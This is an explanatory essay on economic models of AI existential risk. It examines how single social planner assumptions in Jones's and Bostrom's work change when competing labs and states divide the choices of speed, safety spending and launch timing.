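# The Single Social Planner Assumption in the Economics of AI Risk, and What Races Between Firms and States Change

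## What a social planner is and what the objection says

In economics, a social planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone to maximize a stated measure of total welfare. This lets an economist write a question about a whole society, such as how much a country should save or how much it should pay to prevent a rare disaster, as one maximization problem. The solution is called the planner's optimum.

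Economists have recently framed questions about advanced artificial intelligence as choices for a social planner. Charles I. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, wrote two of the central papers in this debate. Both concern existential risk, meaning the chance that AI kills everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) has a single decision-maker choose how long to run an AI that is both productive and dangerous. Under one common assumption about people's preferences, the best choice carries a one in three chance of extinction. When Jones presented the work in May 2023, the Princeton lecture series Markus' Academy (2023) summarized it as two models in which "the social planner chooses whether to use A.I." In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates what share of national income a society should give up to make AI safer.

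Critics reply that nobody makes these choices for everyone. A few companies and governments decide how fast AI advances, each for its own reasons, and together they may arrive at a speed that none of them wants.

### When a planner and a market agree

Convenience is one reason for the device. Another is that, under certain conditions, a planner's optimum also describes what markets do unaided. The first theorem of welfare economics sets out the conditions. Nobody is large enough to move prices alone. Nobody's actions impose unpriced costs or benefits on others. And markets are complete, meaning that people can trade every good for delivery at every date and in every contingency, insurance included. The market outcome is then Pareto efficient: no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. With the usual assumption of diminishing returns, each such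 outcome is also the choice of some planner who maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utility,

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is the utility of person i and wᵢ is the weight that the planner gives it. Which weights fit the market outcome depends on who owned what to begin with. If all people are identical, the question of weights disappears, and an economist can solve one person's problem and read off the behavior of the whole economy. Economists call this stand-in for everyone a representative agent.

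Advanced AI badly violates these conditions. A lab that risks everyone's life bears only a small share of the possible loss. Insurance can't cover human extinction, because no insurer or policyholder would survive it. People not yet born can't pay anyone to reduce the risk. There are also only a few leading labs, each large enough to affect what the others do.

A classroom shows how behavior then parts from the planner's optimum. In the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), the transcript of a talk, Jones describes students who sincerely want to learn but let AI do their assignments, because their classmates will use it and get the better grade. Take two such students, Ann and Ben, with a take-home exam. Writing it unaided teaches a student something worth 3. The top mark is worth 8, a tie splits it, and AI writes the better paper. The payoffs, Ann's first, are these:

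| | Ben writes his own | Ben uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ann writes her own | 7, 7 | 3, 8 |
| Ann uses AI | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

Ann gains 1 by using AI whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben, so both use it and each gets 4. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice. A planner who adds up the two payoffs would have both students write their own papers, for a total of 14 instead of 8. The difference comes from an externality, a cost or benefit to others that an actor does not count when choosing. When Ann switches to AI, she gains 1 and Ben loses 4.

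The contest for the top mark is a race, a competition in which arriving first is worth more than arriving later, so each actor gains by speeding up. The top mark is the prize, the extra value that goes to whoever arrives first. If it were worth only 4, Ann would get 5 by tying with Ben honestly and 4 by switching alone, so both would write their own papers without being made to. The externality would still exist, but the equilibrium would be the same as the planner's optimum.

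Now suppose that the school would move the exam into a supervised room if one of the two students petitioned for it, which would take time and effort equivalent to 4. The move is worth 3 to each student, or 6 in total, so the benefit exceeds the effort. But neither will put in 4 to get 3, and each would rather free ride, which means leaving others to do the work for something that benefits everyone. At Stanford, Jones and his fellow teachers solved the problem themselves by going back to exams in class, though none of them likes it. Competing labs and states have no comparable authority above them that could step in.

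### Four claims inside one objection

The complaint that planner models ignore competition runs together four claims, and a modeler can grant some of them while rejecting others.

One part of the objection is that planner models do not predict what will happen. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft bachelor's thesis, writes that existing papers have largely studied how a benevolent planner would develop AI, whereas in reality nations and labs are likely to race. A race can turn out very differently from a planner's choice. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, they race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has negative expected value. Even a planner who cared only about the firms would stop that race. Actual spending is also far below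 the planner's figures. Jones thinks spending $100 billion a year on AI safety is easy to justify and guesses that companies spend perhaps $1 billion. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's 2025 paper, finds that American spending on asteroid defense falls similarly short of such benchmarks.

This criticism only partly applies to Jones, because he never offered a forecast. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he cautions that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive. Rivalry also doesn't always make the planner's answer a bad forecast. In Currie's own model, a team that is far enough ahead can choose the planner's level of risk and still win, so the outcome matches the planner's. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans is sure that a drastic slowdown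 "ain't happening", but because AI's economic value is too high rather than because of rivalry. A planner who saw the same value might not slow down either.

There is also no one to take the advice. In his abstract, Jones asks when "we" should continue with AI and when "we" should stop, which sounds prescriptive whatever he says elsewhere, but no reader can act as that "we". The blogger harsimony (2024), who likes the framework and extends it in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if!" Chevalier notes that Jones does not say what entity will do the spending.

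Naming an entity would not be enough, because a single lab faces a different choice from the planner's. The planner compares a world with AI to a world without it and rejects AI if the risk is too high. If a lab stops, its rivals go on building AI, so the risk may be nearly the same and someone else gets the rewards. A lab's director could therefore accept every number in the planner's calculation and still not know whether to stop.

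Moreover, some results hold only if policy is optimal. As Jones recounts, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risk but not rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing it, and that faster growth may be the best way through. That argument requires that a richer society actually pays for more safety. If governments free ride on one another, growth brings the dangerous technology sooner without the extra safety that justified faster growth. This objection is more serious than the objection that the advice is addressed to no one, because an actor who followed the advice could make matters worse. It is an application of the theory of the second best, which holds that when one condition of the planner's optimum cannot be met, the best available choice may differ from that optimum in every respect.

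Finally, the word "society" leaves open whose welfare counts, and even a world government in full control of every lab would have to decide that. Jones notes that people with low incomes, who value extra consumption most, would be more willing to gamble on AI than people who are rich or very averse to risk. He told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to take risks than the average person. In the formula above, these are disagreements about whose u to use and how large to make each w. The 2025 paper's baseline gives future generations a weight of zero, and counting just one future generation the size of the present one nearly doubles the optimal spending.

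Even a planner who weights everyone equally must decide how to value the number of people alive. Jones's planner is a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, so twice as many equally happy people count for twice as much. harsimony assumed that AI would double population growth from 1% to 2% a year and tried several ways of valuing the larger population. The highest acceptable extinction risk was 52% under one of them and 8% under another. Jones's planner also treats the death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones concedes that many people would not consider the two equally bad, and that their view could lead to more caution. Coordination among labs does not settle these questions, because a pact to slow down would serve the welfare of the labs that signed it, and everyone else's only as far as their interests overlapped.

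### What Jones concedes

Jones gives the most detailed statement that competition changes the answer, and he has conceded more over time. In the 2023 working paper, he wanted to show which economic forces matter and said he was not giving an exact answer. His conclusion does not say whether AI should be shut down, "even setting aside the important issue of how that could be achieved." In the abstract of the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), he asks the same question about what "we" should do and mentions neither rival labs nor rival states.

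The March 2025 draft is more direct. Jones writes in its last paragraph that AI labs' actions have "huge externalities" and that the equilibrium without intervention is "almost certainly Pareto inefficient", meaning that some other arrangement could help some people and hurt nobody. He then asks which policies would improve on that equilibrium. His example is a tax on GPUs, the chips labs use to train AI, with the revenue going to safety research.

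By September 2025, he had an account of the race itself. In the talk at the San Francisco Fed, he called it "kind of like a prisoner's dilemma", the textbook name for a situation like Ann and Ben's. The head of a lab worries about safety and considers stopping, but five others are racing, so any disaster would happen anyway. The lab head also expects to be more careful than the average competitor and, if all goes well, to become the most famous person in history. Every lab head reasons this way and races, although all would agree to slow down if they could coordinate.

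Jones's remedy in the talk is again a chip tax. A 10% tax would probably change nothing, since buyers already pay so much, so he suggests something more like ten times the price. To the objection that China would then pull ahead, he answers that a contest between two countries resembles the nuclear standoff, because neither wants to kill everyone. They can therefore negotiate, with outside experts inspecting the labs and checking that both sides collect the tax. He calls the problem solvable, but his models cannot justify that much optimism, since they contain no second country. In slides from February 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) repeats that the labs "do not internalize the risks to all of us", meaning that they do not count those risks as their own costs.

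The equations in the 2023 working paper and the 2025 draft have one decision-maker and no rival, so the admission that labs race changes what a reader may infer from the results but not the results themselves.

A modeler might still start with a planner, because the tradeoff between growth and survival is hard to understand even without rivals. The planner's optimum is also a baseline for measuring the damage a race does, which is why Currie, despite criticizing planner models, solves the planner's problem first and then compares the race with it.

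## How planner models compute an acceptable risk and an optimal speed

Jones's planner chooses how long to run AI in one paper and how much to spend on safety in the other. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the choice is a launch date. The arithmetic in all three models is short enough to follow step by step, and in each the author assumes that a single decision applies to the whole world.

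### How long to run a dangerous AI

The simpler model in *The A.I. Dilemma* contains a single choice, a number T. Markus' Academy suggests thinking of T as "years of use", although no time passes in the model and all the growth and danger arrive at once. Using AI for T years raises consumption per person from c₀ to

c = c₀ · exp(gT),

where g is the growth rate with AI. It also exposes everyone to a hazard rate δ, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Humanity survives with probability

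S(T) = exp(−δT).

If humanity survives, N people enjoy the consumption level c forever. Each of them gets utility u(c) per year, and death counts as zero. The planner discounts future utility at a rate ρ and picks T to maximize expected welfare:

exp(−δT) · N · u(c) / ρ.

Suppose the planner is considering one more year of AI. The year carries a probability δ of losing everything, which costs each person δ·u(c). It also raises consumption by the fraction g, which is worth g·c·u′(c) to each person, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner keeps AI running until the cost has risen to equal the benefit. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the rule

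v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c)).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it for the United States from a standard figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. That is $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. As AI makes people richer, they have more to lose by dying, and v rises. When v reaches g/δ, the planner turns AI off.

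How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Jones uses a standard utility function,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

in which γ measures risk aversion and the constant ū makes life better than death. When γ is 1, the function becomes ū + log c, known as log utility, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

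With growth of 10% a year and a hazard rate of 1%, g/δ is 10, and the planner runs AI until v has climbed from 6 to 10. If today's consumption is 1, log utility gives v = 6 + log c, so log c must reach 4, which means consumption must grow about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving 40 years at 1% a year is exp(−0.4), or 67%. With γ at 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by only 57%.

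| Risk aversion γ | Growth in consumption at δ = 1% | Years of AI at δ = 1% | Extinction risk accepted at δ = 1% | Planner's choice at δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% | Stop at once |

At a hazard rate of 2%, g/δ is 5. Life today is worth more than that, so the planner stops at once, whatever the risk aversion. The answer changes quickly between 1% and 2%. With log utility, the planner uses AI for 40 years at 1%, for 20 years at 1.25% and not at all above 1.67%. Jones calls his two hazard rates "completely made up", and his 10% growth rate is deliberately generous. American growth has averaged 2% a year for 150 years, and real American GDP per person only doubled over the past 40 years, according to SIEPR.

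The assumption of a single planner enters this model through T. Survival depends only on T, so T has to represent all the AI use in the world, and setting it to zero removes the danger completely. A lab could not remove the danger by stopping on its own. The population N cancels out of the rule because the planner weighs the possible deaths of all N people against the gains of all N people. An actor who counts a different share of the gains than of the deaths gets a different rule.

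The result does not depend on the planner being benevolent. Everyone in the model is identical and shares equally in the growth and the danger, so a completely selfish person who could set T for the whole world would choose the same T as the planner.

### Whether to accept a one-time gamble

Jones's richer model lets time pass and compresses the danger into a single moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows faster and people may live longer, but at the moment of adoption everyone dies with probability δ. Here Jones names the decision-maker, "a social planner", who adopts AI if

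U(without AI) < (1 − δ) · U(with AI),

where U is total discounted welfare. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

With risk aversion of 2 and Jones's other baseline numbers, welfare per person alive at the start is

U = 7/(d + m) − 1/(d + m + g),

where m is the death rate, g is the growth rate and d is the discount rate minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 1%. The fraction 7/(d + m) is the welfare people would have with unlimited consumption. The fraction subtracted from it is what they miss because their consumption is limited, and it shrinks as growth speeds up.

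Without AI, U is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the shortfall drops from 25 to about 8 and U rises to 342, which makes the highest acceptable risk 4.9%. Unlimited consumption from the first day, which Jones calls a singularity, would remove the whole shortfall, but this would raise U only to 350 and the highest acceptable risk to 7.1%.

Longer lives have a much larger effect because they raise the ceiling on U. If AI also halves the death rate, to 0.5% a year, that ceiling, 7/(d + m), rises from 350 to 467. U is then 458, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 29%. Halving the death rate raises the cutoff from 1.9% to 26.5% when risk aversion is 3, and from 35% to 57% when utility is close to logarithmic.

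A planner who cares more about the future is not necessarily more cautious. Jones lowers d from 1% to −0.45% in the singularity case with risk aversion of 2. If AI does not change the death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the planner places more value on the future that extinction would destroy. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because the planner also places more value on the years of life that AI would add.

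This result does not depend on Jones's assumption of a fixed birth rate, under which fewer deaths mean permanently faster population growth. He also considers a world where the same number of people are born each year and the planner does not discount the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population without changing its long-run growth rate, and a utilitarian planner still accepts a risk of up to 50%.

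One lab could bring about the outcome on the right-hand side of the inequality for everyone by launching. The left-hand side is a world that keeps growing at 2% a year and never faces danger from AI. Only a planner whose refusal binds every lab and government, including future ones, could choose it.

### How much to spend on safety

*The A.I. Dilemma* leaves out the possibility of paying to make AI safer. Jones's 2025 paper studies only that spending and assumes that someone will develop AI. Its decision-maker controls only the safety budget, not how fast AI advances.

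A representative agent has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors go on to enjoy lifetime utility V, which the agent discounts by a factor β. The agent chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V.

At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed:

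u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

Multiply both sides by x, divide them by c·u′(c), and write s for the share of income that goes to safety. The condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η · δ(x) · βV/(c · u′(c)).

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Spending should therefore be high when it reduces the risk effectively, when the risk is large and when people have a lot of valuable life ahead of them. Jones starts with cautious values for all three: η is 0.01, the risk is 1%, and an average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times the $56,000 that an American consumed in 2023. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so even these values justify spending nearly 2% of GDP on safety.

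For a fuller answer, Jones has to say how money reduces the risk. He assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−αNx),

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the part of it that money can remove, α is the effectiveness of spending, and N is the number of people who each spend x. In his baseline the risk is 1% and money can remove half of it. A whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Risk aversion is 2.

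By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent on safety then brings benefits worth about three dollars. Each further dollar removes less risk and takes away consumption that people value more. The benefit of an additional dollar falls to its cost when spending reaches 15.8% of GDP per year for ten years. That spending lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Optimal spending depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the optimum is 5.9%. The optimum can also fall when spending is more effective. If a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the agent spends 12.5%, because by then little is left to remove. The optimum is zero if the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit, which would happen if the risk were 0.1% or if spending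 were five times less effective.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones solved the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values. For example, the initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When Jones raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%. Gilson (2026), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

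The 8.1% is an average across runs, and in each run the agent knows the true risk and the true effectiveness of spending. It isn't a recommended budget, because a planner who had to choose one budget without knowing those values would be solving a different problem, and the answer could be higher or lower. The simulations better support Jones's more modest claim that spending at least 1% of GDP makes sense under most of the assumptions he tried.

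Jones calls his baseline agent "selfish" because it gives no weight to future generations. The word can mislead, because the agent decides how much everyone alive today spends, which no selfish individual can do. The formula for the risk contains Nx, the total spending of N people who each spend x. Jones chooses units in which N equals 1, so N drops out of the calculation, but he still describes η as the effect on the risk "if N people each spend one percent more". A person who could change only their own x would pay the full price of their extra spending but produce only a tiny part of that effect.

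The same step weakens the comparison with Covid-19 that opens the paper. Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP in the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and Jones reasons that a similar risk from AI could justify a similar sacrifice. But a person who stayed home during the pandemic lowered their own chance of infection, whatever their neighbors did, while someone who pays for AI safety research on their own gets almost no protection from it. The pandemic is decent evidence of how much people value survival, but it doesn't show that they would pay for AI safety individually.

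### When to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) has the planner choose when to launch superintelligence, a term he deliberately leaves loose but which means AI far more capable than people. He judges each date only by the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Extinction is therefore bad because it kills those people, and the loss of future generations does not count.

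Bostrom's simplest case allows only two options, launching now or never. People alive today have about 40 more years on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then lengthens the average life as long as

(1 − risk) · 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

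Bostrom's planner accepts a 97% risk and Jones's only 4.9% because Bostrom and Jones make different assumptions about lifespans and the future. Using Bostrom's death rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400 a year, in Jones's formula with risk aversion of 2 raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to about 50%. Setting d to zero as well raises it to 93%. Rivalry doesn't explain the gap, since neither calculation includes a rival.

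Waiting becomes attractive once safety research can lower the risk. Let m₀ be the death rate before launch, 1/40 a year, and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year. A launch today kills everyone with probability p₀, and safety work reduces that probability at a rate r. The expected years of life from a launch at time t are

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀·exp(−rt))/m₁.

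The part before the plus sign counts the years people live while they wait. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Each year of delay makes the launch safer, but about one person in 40 dies before it comes. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below p*, the planner launches immediately. Otherwise the best delay is

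t* = (1/r) · ln(p₀/p*).

If safety work cuts the risk that everyone dies by 10% a year, p* is nearly 19%. A world that starts with a 20% risk should wait eight months, and a world that starts at 50% should wait 9.4 years, so both launch when the risk has fallen to p*.

Faster safety progress lowers the risk the planner will accept but shortens the wait. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 90% a year, the planner waits 1.7 years and launches at a risk of about 1%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the planner should launch immediately, because more people would die during the delay than the extra safety would save. But according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, discounting future years of life by 3% a year changes that immediate launch to a 29-year wait, because the distant centuries that justified launching early now count for little.

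The 40 years are an average, and the planner has to pick one date, which may suit few of the people behind that average. In the earlier example, where the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the same formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict between old and young.

#### What the chooser controls

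These calculations assume a single launch date for the whole world, with no rival who can launch sooner. Bostrom partly relaxes that assumption in a later version of the model, where he divides the time before launch into the years until AGI exists and a deliberate pause before deploying it. He writes that the arrival of AGI depends largely on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. Company leaders or policymakers may have more influence over the pause.

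A pause at that point is also worth more than the same delay earlier, because researchers can then study the actual system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. He also assumes a 3% discount rate, some aversion to gambling with one's lifespan, and a life after AGI that is twice as good as life today. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 20% and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and both pauses end exactly when safety progress slows down.

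When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the arrival of AGI, the advice reverses. With a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is now to get AGI immediately and delay its launch for about four years, which is 11 months earlier than it would have launched without intervention. With a starting risk of 20%, the launch comes 3.7 years early. So two decision-makers with the same values and beliefs could disagree about whether to hurry because only one of them can speed up AGI's arrival.

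In another version of the model, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns about it from safety tests that the system passes or fails. The best plan is then a rule for when to launch based on the results, which does better than any fixed date. In a scenario where AGI already exists, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because systems that keep passing can launch early. Bostrom notes that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are "willing and able" to act on the results. A lab that would lose its lead by waiting might be neither willing nor able to delay a launch after a failed test.

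Bostrom acknowledges that he has written as if the world could choose when AGI arrives. "Nobody has full control over AGI timelines," he writes, and different actors want different things, so he does not offer his optimal delays as policy. The leading lab could pause by using its lead to take extra precautions, an option he finds relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who leads, and that any lead is only a few months. A lead that short might allow the 3.6-month pause but not the 1.3-year one, and a 9.4-year delay would require governments to hold back every competitor.

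## What happens when the same choice is divided among several actors

Jones's two models can show part of what competition changes when several actors make the choice instead of one. The divided versions below are illustrations based on his numbers, not models he published. They include no prize for arriving first, so any departure from the planner's optimum comes only from dividing the choice.

### Dividing the choice of speed

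In a simple model, four blocs each have a quarter of the world's population and are each as rich as the United States. Every bloc runs its own AI and counts only its own people. One more year of AI in a bloc raises that bloc's consumption by g and, through trade and copied ideas, raises everyone else's by a fraction f of that. The extra year also has probability δ of killing everyone in all four blocs.

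For its own people, the bloc compares a gain of g with a loss of δ·v, where v is again the value of a year of life in years of consumption. It keeps its AI running as long as

g/δ > v,

which is the rule Jones's planner follows. But a planner for the whole world has to average the gain over people who receive different amounts. If the bloc holds a share k of the world's population, the planner lets it continue only as long as

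(g/δ) · (k + f(1 − k)) > v.

Dividing Jones's growth rate of 10% by his lower hazard rate of 1% gives 10. The bloc continues because 10 is greater than 6, his value of life today. If f is 0.2, the planner multiplies 10 by 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75, which is 0.4, and stops because the result, 4, is less than 6.

All four blocs reason alike, so all four run AI. Consumption then grows by 16% a year everywhere, 10% from a bloc's own AI and 2% from each of the other three, while the hazard rate is 4% a year. With log utility, each bloc stops when v reaches 10, after 25 years. By then, the chance that everyone has died is 63%. Expected utility has fallen from 6 to 3.7, so every bloc would have been better off if none had started. With risk aversion of 2, they stop in less than three years, when the chance that everyone has died is 11%, but they are all still worse off than if none had started.

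If the gains spread as evenly as the danger, f is 1 and the term in brackets becomes 1. The bloc and the planner then follow the same rule, so the number of actors alone creates no gap between them. With log utility, for example, the four blocs might run AI for ten years each, for the same total of 40 years and the same 33% risk that Jones's single planner chose.

An actor has an incentive to take more risk than a single planner would when its share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm. Bearing only a fraction of the harm doesn't create that incentive by itself. A bloc with a quarter of the world's people suffers a quarter of the deaths, and if it also received only a quarter of the benefits, it would face the planner's tradeoff on a smaller scale. This qualifies a common explanation of why AI developers take too much risk. In a lecture, *The economics of human extinction*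 (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh says that firms and states capture much of the benefit of a dangerous technology and bear only a fraction of the harm.

The result depends heavily on f, which Jones's papers don't estimate. In the four-bloc example, the planner and the blocs disagree about whether to start only if f is below 0.47. But f could also be above 1. Suppose a year of AI gives a bloc's own people 5% and everyone else 10%, because foreign customers get most of the benefit. The bloc stops because 5 is less than 6, while the planner counts the average gain of 8.75 and would like the bloc to continue. A prize for arriving first lowers f, since the winner's gain comes partly at the losers' expense.

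When f is low, one bloc's restraint also reduces the risk by less than one might expect. If one of the four blocs never runs AI, the other three lose the 2% a year they would have gained from that bloc's AI, so they take longer to become rich enough to stop. With log utility, they run their own AI for almost 29 years instead of 25. Total use falls by 14% rather than by a quarter, and the extinction risk falls only from 63% to 58%. The bloc that never runs AI ends up worse off than if it had run it too.

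Richer and poorer blocs will also disagree about when to stop. With risk aversion of 2, a country that consumes half as much per person as the United States has a v of 2.5. It would start using AI at any hazard rate below 4% a year, while the United States would refuse any rate above 1.7%.

### Dividing the safety budget

Safety spending is different because the payer bears the whole cost and everyone shares the benefit. When there is more than one payer, they therefore spend less in total than a single planner would, whatever happens to the gains from AI.

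In Jones's spending model, the best level of x satisfies

exp(αNx) = αN · φδ₀ · βV/u′(c).

His baseline values turn this into an equation with one unknown:

- αN is 6.93, because a year's GDP, which is a tenth of the decade's income, has to eliminate half of the removable risk, and exp(−6.93/10) is 0.5.
- φδ₀, the removable risk, is half of 1%, or 0.005.
- β, the discount factor for ten years at 1% a year, is 0.904.
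- V/u′(c) is 135 · (1 − x)². Jones starts from a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption and takes off a quarter, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the decade ends. The squared term appears because people value each dollar more as safety spending leaves them less to consume.

Multiplying these together gives

exp(6.93x) = 4.23 · (1 − x)².

At x = 0.158, both sides are about 3, which reproduces Jones's 15.8% of GDP. The first dollar spent on safety yields $4.23 in benefits. Jones's rougher approximation put this at about $3.

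Now split the world into n equal blocs that each count only their own people. A dollar from one bloc lowers the risk by as much as before, but the bloc counts only 1/n of the lives, so its condition is

exp(6.93x) = (4.23/n) · (1 − x)².

| Number of blocs | Benefit to the payer of the first dollar | Spending, share of GDP | Remaining extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.23 | 15.8% | 0.67% |
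| 2 | $2.12 | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| 3 | $1.41 | 3.8% | 0.88% |
| 4 | $1.06 | 0.6% | 0.98% |
| 5 | $0.85 | 0% | 1% |

Each of two blocs behaves exactly like a single planner who believes the risk is half as large. With five blocs, no bloc spends anything, although the first dollar would still be worth $4.23 to the world.

One generous bloc can't simply make up the difference. If one of two blocs spends the full 15.8% whatever the other does, the other faces a smaller risk, so its best response is to cut its own spending from 8.3% to 3.6%. This free riding cancels more than half of the generous bloc's extra spending.

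The percentages in the table reflect a mistake in Jones's model. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, but Jones calculates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years of GDP. According to his August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75% in the baseline. Since he values a life at about 120 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.25% of 120, or 0.3 years, less than a third of its cost.

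The equation mistakenly measures spending in decades of income but the value of life in years of consumption, so it overstates the value of safety tenfold. With matching units, the first dollar spent on safety returns 42 cents of benefit at a risk of 1%, so even a single planner would spend nothing. The table's spending figures are correct for a starting risk of 10%, but the remaining risks are then ten times as large. Jones's 10 million simulations use the same equation, so their averages are also too high. The correction does not remove the effect of dividing the choice, because each bloc still counts only 1/n of the benefit.

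It is also unclear whose GDP the model describes. The table treats Jones's single planner as acting for the whole world, but his figures for income and the value of life come from the United States. If American spending alone could reduce the risk as much as he assumes, his baseline already describes one country protecting only its own citizens, and a planner for the whole world would count many more lives.

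### Safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good if its provider can't keep anyone from enjoying it, and if one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. A lower risk of human extinction fits this definition across borders. In September 2024, scientists meeting in Venice called on the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good", according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about the label. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they use the history of climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether and how the label is useful.

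The label doesn't fit everything called AI safety. A company that makes its model more reliable can charge customers for the improvement, and a country that protects its own power grid from AI-assisted attacks keeps most of the benefit. Chevalier bases her main criticism of Jones on this distinction. His model doesn't specify who does the spending, so she extends it in the way she considers natural, by having each national government spend on behalf of its citizens in proportion to GDP. The comparison with Covid-19 then fails for countries, as it does for individuals, because a government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but a government that pays to prevent extinction can't give its citizens priority. What America has spent to save some American lives is therefore weak evidence of what it would spend to save everyone everywhere.

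In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh adds that dangerous capabilities bring profit or strategic advantage to whoever develops them, while much of the benefit of defending against them goes to rivals and future generations. The divided models produce the same imbalance in incentives if f is low, and each bloc runs AI for longer and spends less on safety than the planner would.

An actor can still gain from paying for a public good alone if it is cheap enough. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley weigh costs and benefits for the United States, counting only American lives. Their package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go to biosecurity, and AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. They assume that the package would lower the chance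 of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Because at least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, the package would save an expected 181,500 of 330 million Americans. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted by 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, still well above the cost.

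The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so in the divided version of Jones's model it would spend nothing. Shulman and Thornley reach the opposite conclusion mainly because they assume that safety is much cheaper. In Jones's baseline, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs about a third of a year's GDP, which is roughly $10 trillion for the United States, or 25 times the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. They defend the 0.1 points as a low bar, and their own best guess is 0.5, but neither figure comes from data. Whether a single country has reason to pay for safety therefore depends on how much risk a dollar removes, which nobody knows for AI.

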